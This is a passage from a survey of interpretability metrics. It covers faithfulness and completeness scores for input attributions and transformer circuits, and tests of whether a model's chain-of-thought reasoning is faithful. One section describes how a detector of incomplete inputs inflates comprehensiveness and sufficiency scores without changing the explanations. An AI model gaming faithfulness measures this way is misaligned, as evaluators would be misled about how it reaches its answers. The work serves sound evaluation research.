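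Shanklin and colleagues constructed a similar case with four features and three attributions, in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different attribution first. Adding a feature never lowers the score in their model, so the rankings can differ even when the classifier doesn't behave strangely. But constructed examples can't show how often the measures disagree about real models.

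### A test from psychology

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) reports what appears to be the earliest direct psychometric test of these measures. The researchers trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures in ten classes. They applied four attribution methods to each of 10,000 test images to produce saliency maps, which give every pixel a number. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

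They treated the network as the person taking the tests, the attribution methods as the tests, and each image as a rater. One question was whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha answers it:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in this study was 0.48, for AOPC after 100 altered pixels. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37, so part of the consistency came from the edge detector getting the same rank each time.

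A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the measure is flawed. One attribution method may be more faithful on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of trucks, in which case even a perfect measure would rank them differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the network, the attribution methods and the measures.

The researchers also asked whether different measures agreed about the maps from one method. They used two versions of AOPC, one that alters the most relevant pixels first, so a large loss is good, and one that alters the least relevant first, so a small loss is good. Their third measure, called "faithfulness", correlates each pixel's attribution with the loss from altering that pixel alone. Faithfulness correlation is similar but replaces whole sets of pixels. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings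 instead of raw scores. Each range covers the four methods and the edge detector.

| Pair of measures | Correlation across images |
|---|---|
| One-pixel correlation and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| One-pixel correlation and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, with two kinds of altered pixel | 0.57 to 0.77 |

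The negative correlations in the second row suggest agreement, since a low score is good in the least-relevant-first version, but they are very weak. A positive correlation in the third row is more troubling, because it means that maps with good scores on one version tended to have bad scores on the other. One likely reason is that, for some pictures, altering almost any pixels lowers the network's score, regardless of how the map ranks them.

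The last row compares two versions of the same measure that differ only in the replacement, which is the average color in one and random colors in the other. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is close to a test of reliability. A measure that agrees only this well with a slightly altered version of itself is unlikely to agree much better with a different measure.

The edge detector was among the best methods on the least-relevant-first version of AOPC, although it uses no information about the network. It marks large areas of uniform color as unimportant. Replacing those areas with an average color removes little that the network could use, so a method can score well because of a property of the images.

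Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one task. They offer their results as an illustration that such measures can be unreliable, and they warn against generalizing from them. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, adapted two of the reliability tests to a new set of measures. These measures used mosaics of four pictures and checked whether an attribution for "sports car" fell on the pictures of sports cars. They noted that little other research had tested the measures themselves.

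### Better agreement on averages

Later work has found more agreement in some settings. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on document-processing tasks, using four models and eight datasets. AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation gave strongly correlated rankings of the methods. Sensitivity-n agreed moderately with these measures, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65.

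This result is compatible with the earlier one because Tomsett and colleagues correlated scores on individual images, while Saifullah and colleagues averaged each method's scores over a dataset before comparing the rankings. Averaging cancels much of the noise. The 13 methods also included several that did badly on most measures, and measures agree more easily on large differences, as with Chanin's deliberately different autoencoders. The averaged results are somewhat reassuring for a company choosing an attribution method, but the results on individual inputs are more relevant to a rejected loan applicant, who has only one explanation.

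The agreement is also better evidence of reliability than of validity, because the measures that agreed all altered parts of the input and used the same replacement values. Saifullah and colleagues computed correlations among faithfulness measures and, separately, among measures of how complex an explanation is. A test of discriminant validity would also need the correlations between the two groups of measures.

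Neither infidelity nor monotonicity correlated with any other faithfulness measure in this study. Monotonicity checks whether the score changes steadily as researchers alter parts of the input in order. One small irregularity is enough to fail this check, so monotonicity was almost always zero. Infidelity gave nearly the same value to most methods. Because the two measures barely distinguished the methods, their lack of correlation doesn't show that they ranked the methods differently from the other measures.

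Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2025) that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to use several varied measures and report where they disagree. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a measure should report how it correlates with related ones. Readers would then know when two scores called "faithfulness" are likely to differ.

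### Telling a real explanation from a random one

Faithfulness measures can disagree about which explanation is best, so researchers need a way to decide which measure to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which four explanations were compared for a classifier's answer on the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The explanation from LIME, a popular attribution method, ranked first on one measure and last on another, sufficiency. The reverse was true of another explanation.

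They proposed to judge measures by their diagnosticity. If explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, diagnosticity is the probability that the measure also gives u the better score:

diagnosticity = P(u scores better than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

No one has a set of pairs in which u is certain to be more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real attribution methods with explanations made of random numbers, assuming the real ones are nearly always more faithful. They proved that if the random explanation is more faithful in at most 5 percent of the pairs, the estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, the language model BERT and a simpler convolutional network.

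| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (as a correlation) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between importance and probability | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words to remove before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last measure looks far worse than chance mainly because of ties. Removing one word rarely changes the model's answer, so both explanations usually get the same score, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute. Each requires at most five runs of the model, while the two correlation measures require one per word.

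These figures don't show which measure is the most valid. Telling a real explanation from random numbers is an easy test, and even the best measure failed on almost one pair in four. Two measures could both do well on this test and still rank LIME and its competitors in opposite orders. The design may also favor comprehensiveness, because one of the real methods rates each word by how much the model's probability falls when that word is missing, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures.

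In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by known amounts and checked which of six measures detected the damage. Infidelity failed to detect that an explanation's values had been shuffled. Two measures that reward short or concentrated explanations scored damaged ones higher than intact ones. This is less surprising than infidelity's failure, since an explanation can become simpler by losing information.

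They also proposed a measure that adds up the effects an explanation assigns to each feature and checks how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. The attribution method that scored best depended on whether the features were correlated, so a method's rank can change with the dataset even when the measure stays the same.

### A better score for the same explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that two measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can improve when neither the explanations nor the predictions have changed. A measure of faithfulness should not improve in that case. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

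Their method works because a review with words missing looks different from a complete one. They trained a second model to recognize whether a text was complete, contained only the words in the rationale, or contained only the remaining words. Complete texts went to the original classifier. The program reported full confidence in the original answer when given the rationale alone, and no confidence in it when given the remaining words.

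If the classifier is 70 percent confident that a review is positive, and 40 percent confident without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the added program, the confidence without the rationale is zero, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest possible value for this review.

On a set of film reviews, comprehensiveness for one attribution method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's accuracy score stayed at 92.4. Hsia and colleagues also subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get a combined score, which can be at most 1. Its average rose from 0.14 to 0.78. With the added program, even randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

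The scores are right about the new model formed by the classifier and the added program, which does lose all confidence when the rationale is missing. But they describe what the model does with fragments, and a user wants to know why it gave its answer to a complete review. The scores can fail to reflect those reasons even when nobody is cheating, because ordinary models also differ in how they handle fragments. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that such differences undermine comparisons of faithfulness scores between models.

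### Inputs the model never saw

All of these results are open to the objection that a model given a text with missing words may simply be reacting to a broken sentence. The same objection applies to zero ablation. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested it in a controlled setting where the correct attributions are known. Measures that work by altering inputs matched the correct attributions much less consistently when the altered pixels had values absent from the network's training data.

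One reply is to choose the replacement carefully. Saifullah and colleagues tried several ways of replacing random parts of documents and kept the ones that lowered the models' performance least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But a replacement can also do little damage because it leaves information behind. When Tomsett and colleagues gave every pixel along an edge in a picture the average color, only the contrast changed, and the edge remained visible.

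*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) replaces words with fluent text from a language model instead of deleting them. Different text generators gave consistent results, while other ways of replacing words gave inconsistent ones. However, the new text adds information of its own, as it does in resampling ablation.

A gentler option is to remove words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its attribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this favors methods that give higher scores. Suppose two methods rank three words in the same order, but one scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second 0.6, so the first has an advantage on sufficiency just because more of the text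 is left. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected number of kept words equal across methods. In tests on two language models with this correction, their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency, which suggests that the two measures can still disagree.

Researchers can also change the model so that incomplete inputs are familiar. One procedure removes the supposedly important parts from all the training data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. Hsia and colleagues object that the new model is no longer the one that needed explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by masking words during the training of the model to be explained. Masked texts consistently passed a statistical test of familiarity only for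 models trained this way, though passing cannot prove that the texts are familiar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training prepared it for those interventions. By that definition, deleting words cannot establish that an attribution is faithful if the model was never trained on inputs with missing words.

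A measure that uses familiar inputs can still pass rationales chosen without any information about how the classifier reached its answer. EVAL-X, for example, trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and tests how well it can classify a text from the rationale alone. It is supposed to catch rationales that merely encode the answer, like Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations. Hsia and colleagues built such rationales by taking the classifier's answer and selecting the ten words in the review that were most typical of that answer in the training data. The separate model classified 83.7 percent of the reviews correctly from these words, which was close enough to the original classifier's 92.5 percent on full reviews for the rationales to pass.

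## Do the faithfulness and completeness scores of circuits measure what their names say?

Researchers score the faithfulness of a circuit much as they score the sufficiency of a rationale. They keep the selected part, replace everything else and check how much of the model's behavior remains. With circuits, they replace activations inside the model instead of words in its input. This involves more choices, and a different choice can turn a mediocre score into a perfect one. Researchers also use "completeness" for different tests, which can give opposite results on the same circuit.

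### Formulas for faithfulness

In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is a circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference after researchers ablate everything outside C. F(∅) is the same average after they ablate every component, which leaves an empty circuit.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured the faithfulness of their IOI circuit by the gap between F(M) and F(C), which should be small. GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. This percentage is the recovered logit difference:

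recovered logit difference = F(C) / F(M) × 100

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first subtracted the score of the empty circuit:

normalized faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

Subtracting F(∅) matters if the model still favors the right answer with everything ablated. Suppose F(M) is 4, F(C) is 3 and F(∅) is 2. The circuit recovers 75 percent of the logit difference, but its normalized faithfulness is only (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

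Other researchers use the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × log [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability the full model assigns to token t, and q(t) is the probability the circuit assigns to it. A divergence of 0 means the two probabilities are equal for every token.

A circuit can recover the full model's logit difference perfectly and still have a poor KL divergence. Suppose the full model gives "Anna" a probability of 60 percent and "Tom" 3 percent, while the circuit gives them 2 percent and 0.1 percent and puts the rest on words like "the". In both, "Anna" is 20 times as likely as "Tom", so the circuit recovers 100 percent of the logit difference. But the KL divergence is about 1.8, because the circuit has mostly lost the information that a name should come next. The logit difference can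 also hide errors that cancel. A circuit that overestimates it on half the sentences and underestimates it on the other half can match the model's average exactly. Errors on different sentences cannot cancel in the KL divergence because it is never negative.

A high score on any of these formulas usually requires a larger circuit, which is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues set a strict cutoff to keep the number of nodes manageable in the circuit they interpreted in detail, for verbs separated from their subjects by a relative clause. That circuit had 86 nodes and a normalized faithfulness of 0.21.

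### Two completeness tests and three heads

A faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model holds in reserve. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had taken over the job, and the researchers named them backup name movers. They therefore required a circuit to keep behaving like the model when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, this gap should be small:

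incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for a simpler test. They ablate the whole circuit, keep the rest of the model, and compute the normalized faithfulness of what is left:

completeness = [F(M without C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

The ideal score is 0, since a circuit must have missed something if the rest of the model can still do the task.

These tests can give conflicting results for a model with only three heads. Head H0 finds information and passes it to H1, which produces the answer. H2 normally does nothing, but if H1 is missing, H2 reads from H0 and produces the answer. Suppose F is 1 when the model does the task and 0 when it fails. Suppose also that a researcher proposes the circuit {H0, H1}.

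| Parts removed (K) | Circuit without K | Model without K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H0 and H1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly complete on Marks and colleagues' test, because ablating both of its heads leaves only H2, which does nothing without H0. But it fails Wang and colleagues' test as badly as possible, because removing H1 alone stops the circuit, while the full model still works using H2.

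The simpler test is a special case of the stricter one. If K is the whole circuit, the circuit without K is empty, and the gap equals the numerator of Marks and colleagues' formula. With the same ablation and the same measure, a circuit that passes for every K must therefore also pass the simpler test. Niels and Iván point out in a LessWrong post that faithfulness is also a special case, in which K is empty. A circuit with low faithfulness therefore counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra component that harms it and removing that component would make it "complete".

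Whether H2 belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. H2 contributes nothing when the model runs normally, so an account of normal operation can leave it out. But someone who plans to stop the behavior by disabling H1 needs to know about H2, because otherwise the plan will fail. Niels and Iván see including backup heads as a design decision with arguments on both sides.

Wang and colleagues couldn't try every K, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Subsets chosen at random or by head type gave small gaps. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, most of the original 3.56. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the full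 circuit, which was off by 0.46. But it was less complete, and random subsets were enough to show this.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes a circuit as complete if it includes every important component, even those that make the model worse at the task. This definition is close to the ordinary meaning of the word, but has no formula. The paper considers measuring completeness by overlap with a manually found circuit, but notes that the manual circuit may be unreliable.

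For input attributions, "completeness" is also an axiom that some researchers want every attribution method to satisfy. It requires the attributions to add up to the change in the model's output between a neutral baseline input and the real one. If the score rises from 0.2 on the baseline to 0.9 on "I loved the music", then 0.6 for "loved" and 0.1 for "music" satisfy the axiom. So would 0.1 for "loved" and 0.6 for "music", even if the model ignores "music". Satisfying the axiom is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, although Shanklin and colleagues observe that some papers treat "completeness" and "faithfulness" as synonyms.

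### When is a circuit minimal?

Wang and colleagues' remaining criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude parts that do nothing. For every component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components for which this number is large:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

K is needed because heads can back each other up. Removing H1 from a circuit that contains all three heads has no effect, but removing it after H2 does. Removing each head in the IOI circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value for some K, which is a low bar for calling a head necessary.

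A circuit can also pass this test with parts it doesn't need. In an example from Niels and Iván, component A does the whole task, while two others always output +1 and −1. Removing only one of them makes the sum wrong, so each counts as necessary, but removing both changes nothing. If the researcher had treated the pair as a single node, that node would have failed the test. Whether a circuit counts as minimal can therefore depend on how finely the researcher divides the model.

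### How the 87 percent moves

The score of 87 percent for the IOI circuit also depends on how the researchers ran the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or into each head's query, key and value
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
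- what to replace the activations with
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions
- whether to start from a normal run and remove information, or from a corrupted run and restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning that the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. This was awkward because edge ablation best represents the original hypothesis. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than at only the specified ones.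 Averaging the replacement activations over more sentences raised the score. Scores were also higher on sentences that mention the right name second than on those that mention it first.

The order of the arithmetic also changes the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200 and 80, which average 140. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. It also produced outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, because the model sometimes gives the two names nearly equal logits and the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000 percent.

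The replacement activations can also change what a score of zero means. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that helps Pythia 2.8B recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With the whole model mean-ablated, it answered correctly about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With resampling, it was never correct, because the new activations came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model toward that sport. The circuit also scored 0 percent with resampling. The study that found the circuit aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this score does not refute it, but a reader who saw only the score might conclude that the circuit was worthless.

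### Good averages and bad cases

A circuit can do well on average and still fail on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. The circuits cover IOI, the docstring task (completing a Python function's documentation with the name of its next parameter) and Greater-Than (continuing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41). For each task, the paper paired each of 1,000 normal inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between model and circuit for all million pairs.

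| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst IOI cases involved someone giving a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, though they did not identify those parts. For Greater-Than, the circuit's top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. Those cases typically paired a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted input that allowed almost any answer, so a large divergence was predictable.

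These figures come from a harsher test than the original evaluations, in which the corrupted sentence usually differed from the normal one only in its names. Here the place and object could differ too. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one corrupted input, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the normal input didn't contain it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that important components lie outside the circuit. It also means that the score depends on the corrupted input as well as the circuit, as the sports example suggested.

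Averages can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits output the wrong name when the full model does. GPT-2 Small makes this mistake on about 1 percent of IOI sentences, so a circuit can fail to reproduce nearly all of these mistakes without much effect on its average. The table gives their results for Wang and colleagues' circuit. "Learned constants" are replacement values that the researchers optimized to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's.

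| Ablation | Normalized faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Learned constants | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

With mean ablation, the circuit looks almost perfectly faithful but gives the right name in most of the cases where the model gives the wrong one. It is an excellent description of how to solve the task, but it would be little help to someone trying to find out why the model fails. With resampling, the circuit has the lowest faithfulness and reproduces the most model errors, partly because it makes more mistakes of every kind, including on 8.8 percent of the sentences that the model gets right.

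The circuit may reproduce fewer errors because models make mistakes on close calls, where any small disturbance could change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. This narrowed the gap on several other tasks, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit they tested. They also added 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the published circuit. On new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of errors, up from 14.2 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. So at least some of the errors have identifiable causes that the original circuit left out.

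### Doing the task or matching the model

A circuit that does the task well and a circuit that matches the model can be different circuits, and "faithfulness" has covered both. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats these as two valid goals and gives each its own score. Both start from f(k), the normalized faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges:

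circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

circuit-model distance (CMD) = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

A high CPR is good, and so is a CMD near 0. Both scores cover the whole range of circuit sizes, so researchers don't have to pick a cutoff for including an edge. In practice, they measure a few sizes and estimate the area from those.

Suppose one search program finds circuits with normalized faithfulness of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0 at three equally spaced sizes, and another finds circuits with 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0. Averaged over the three sizes, the second program has the better CPR, 1.2 against 0.93. Its CMD is worse, 0.2 against 0.07, because two of its circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A program can get scores above 1 by leaving out components like the negative name movers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*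 (2025) suggests using CPR to find circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD to explain the full algorithm behind a behavior, including unwanted behavior.

*MIB* intended CMD to give credit for finding any component with a strong effect, whether it helps or harms. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a program which correctly identifies harmful components will include them in its small circuits, which then do badly at the task and get a worse CMD. CMD also uses the average preference for the right answer, so a circuit could match the model perfectly by this measure and still miss most of the model's errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an automatically found IOI circuit with 6,498 edges had a normalized faithfulness of 0.987 under mean ablation but reproduced 41.7 percent of the model's errors.

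### Can overlap replace faithfulness?

Some researchers have judged a new circuit by how many parts it shares with one that people found by hand. High overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a single missing edge can disable a circuit while barely changing the overlap. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared the two measures on GPT-2 Small. Edge attribution patching, a fast method for finding circuits, had a good reputation because its circuits shared many nodes with manual ones. On subject-verb agreement, however, its circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because the method scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low.

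The paper also measured the overlap between pairs of circuits for different tasks and ran each circuit on the other's task. Overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 when measured by shared nodes and 0.83 when measured by shared edges. These correlations are impressive by psychology's standards for convergent validity, but much of the correlation comes from easy cases, since circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed.

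In the middle of the range, overlap predicted little about how faithful one task's circuit would be on another task. One circuit completed phrases like "Tirana, the capital of", and another named the category of a thing, as in "diamonds, and other". Their node overlap was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't reflect this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

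### Choosing between two circuits

A researcher may use a faithfulness score to decide which of two circuits to keep. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested such decisions on pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts. To check these scores, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model under resampling (or, for Greater-Than, a valid year) on 100 other prompts. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better KL score had the lower count.

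The researchers began with known circuits and replaced some of their components with others from outside the circuit. On Greater-Than, the KL score misranked 4.4 percent of the pairs with resampling and 53.4 percent with zero ablation, which is about as bad as chance. The researchers then compared circuits from four search programs on four language-model tasks. With resampling, the KL score misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 percent of the pairs, depending on the program.

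The yardstick is itself an ablation score, so the study compares two ways of measuring faithfulness. The jump on Greater-Than shows that KL divergence under zero ablation disagrees with accuracy under resampling. That is unsurprising given Miller and colleagues' results, and a yardstick based on zero ablation might have made resampling look like the faulty method. Geng and colleagues offer some support for their choice of yardstick. In ten small models with known mechanisms, the true circuits scored between 97 and 100 percent, and circuits generally scored lower as the researchers replaced more of their parts. But the published docstring circuit scored only 34 percent, and the researchers acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without reproducing its mechanism.

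The misrankings among the search programs' circuits need another explanation, because both scores used resampling there. Many of these pairs were nearly tied. The circuit that the KL score wrongly ranked higher was worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average, and on IOI one answer out of 300 is a third of a point. KL divergence also depends on the whole vocabulary, whereas the yardstick depends only on the chosen answer. But among the altered circuits for the language-model tasks, the circuit ranked higher was worse by at least 5 points in 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling.

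Using several scores gives limited protection against choosing the worse circuit. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the search programs, the KL divergence, the logit difference and a similar difference in probabilities were all better for the circuit that did worse on the yardstick. All three scores come from the same ablated runs, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are valid.

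Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The heads inside a circuit keep computing during an ablation, but they receive replacement inputs. A circuit may score well because it handles these unusual inputs, even if it matches the model less closely than another circuit does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. For 96 pairs, they found a selection that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on prompts they had not used in the search. Restoring about 5 percent of the available groups of connections was enough for 60 pairs.

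This is good evidence that a circuit's surroundings affect its rank, but weaker evidence that the restored ranking is right, since the original signals may carry information that the circuit couldn't compute itself. To tell whether distortion causes wrong rankings in particular, we would also want to know how often the same procedure reverses correct rankings.

### Different questions or bad measurement?

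One reply is that different ablations suit different questions, each of them legitimate. Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They say that a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next should use zero ablation. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves in place the information that a name comes next, so it suits a researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

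Miller and colleagues' best example is a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a program, so its mechanism is known. It reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One edge carries only each letter's position, which is the same for every string, so the circuit needs that edge under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier study had tested three search methods that used resampling, or an approximation of it, against an answer key based on zero ablation, and none fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues based the answer key on resampling instead and had all three methods work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

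The reply works well for this model and for much of the difference between zero and mean ablation. It is less convincing for some other details that change the score, such as whether the replacement activations are averaged over seven sentences or a hundred. Nobody studying GPT-2 Small is specifically interested in the effect of that choice, so a score that depends on it has a measurement problem. The reply also doesn't help with context distortion if the researcher is asking about the intact model, because every ablation changes the model.

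The reply also limits what a good score can show. If the 87 percent measures only how well 26 heads choose between two names while all the other heads are held at their averages, it is not enough to show that those heads are how GPT-2 Small does the task.

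## Do tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful agree?

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful much as they test a circuit or an input attribution. They change the question, the written reasoning or the model's weights, and check whether the answer responds as it should if the reasoning is faithful. These tests often give conflicting results for the same model, partly because some count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness and others count an unchanged one.

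### Seven tests of one text

Suppose a model has to pick the animal that lays eggs: (A) a bat, (B) a platypus or (C) a dolphin. It writes that most mammals bear live young, that the platypus is an exception, and that the answer is therefore B.

| Test | What researchers do | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | add "A professor thinks the answer is A" to the question | the model switches to A and its reasoning mentions the professor |
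| Early answering | cut the reasoning off before the platypus comes up | the answer changes |
| Filler tokens | replace the reasoning with dots | the answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | write "bat" for "platypus" and let the model continue | the answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | reword the beginning and let the model continue | the answer stays the same |
| CC-SHAP | compare which words of the question influence the answer and the reasoning | the same words influence both |
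| Unlearning | train the model to forget one step | the answer changes |

The four tests that damage or reword the reasoning come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. Those tests gave yes-or-no results. Later versions often measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, which also detects effects too small to change the answer.

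CC-SHAP compares how much each word of the question affects the answer with how much it affects the reasoning, without editing the text. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) compute a Shapley value for each word of the question, which is the word's average effect on the output when they add it to different subsets of the other words. They do this for the answer and for every word of the reasoning, turn the values into shares, and take the cosine similarity of the two sets of shares. If three words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the answer and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the reasoning, the score is 0.98. If their shares in the reasoning are instead 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.46.

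For the unlearning test, researchers split the reasoning into steps. They train the model, one step at a time, to be less likely to predict that step's main words, while keeping its predictions on other text nearly unchanged. Then they ask the question again. In the original version, by Tutek and colleagues, the reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer.

### One model at 0 and at 100 percent

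Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of examples that passed on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 5 | 0 |
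| Paraphrasing | 47 | 99 | 100 |

With 100 examples, sampling error is at most about 10 points either way, so it can't explain gaps of this size. The clearest case is GPT-2, which hardly ever changes its answer, whatever researchers do to the text. It therefore fails every test that requires a change and passes every test that requires stability. We can't learn much from these scores about the quality of its explanations.

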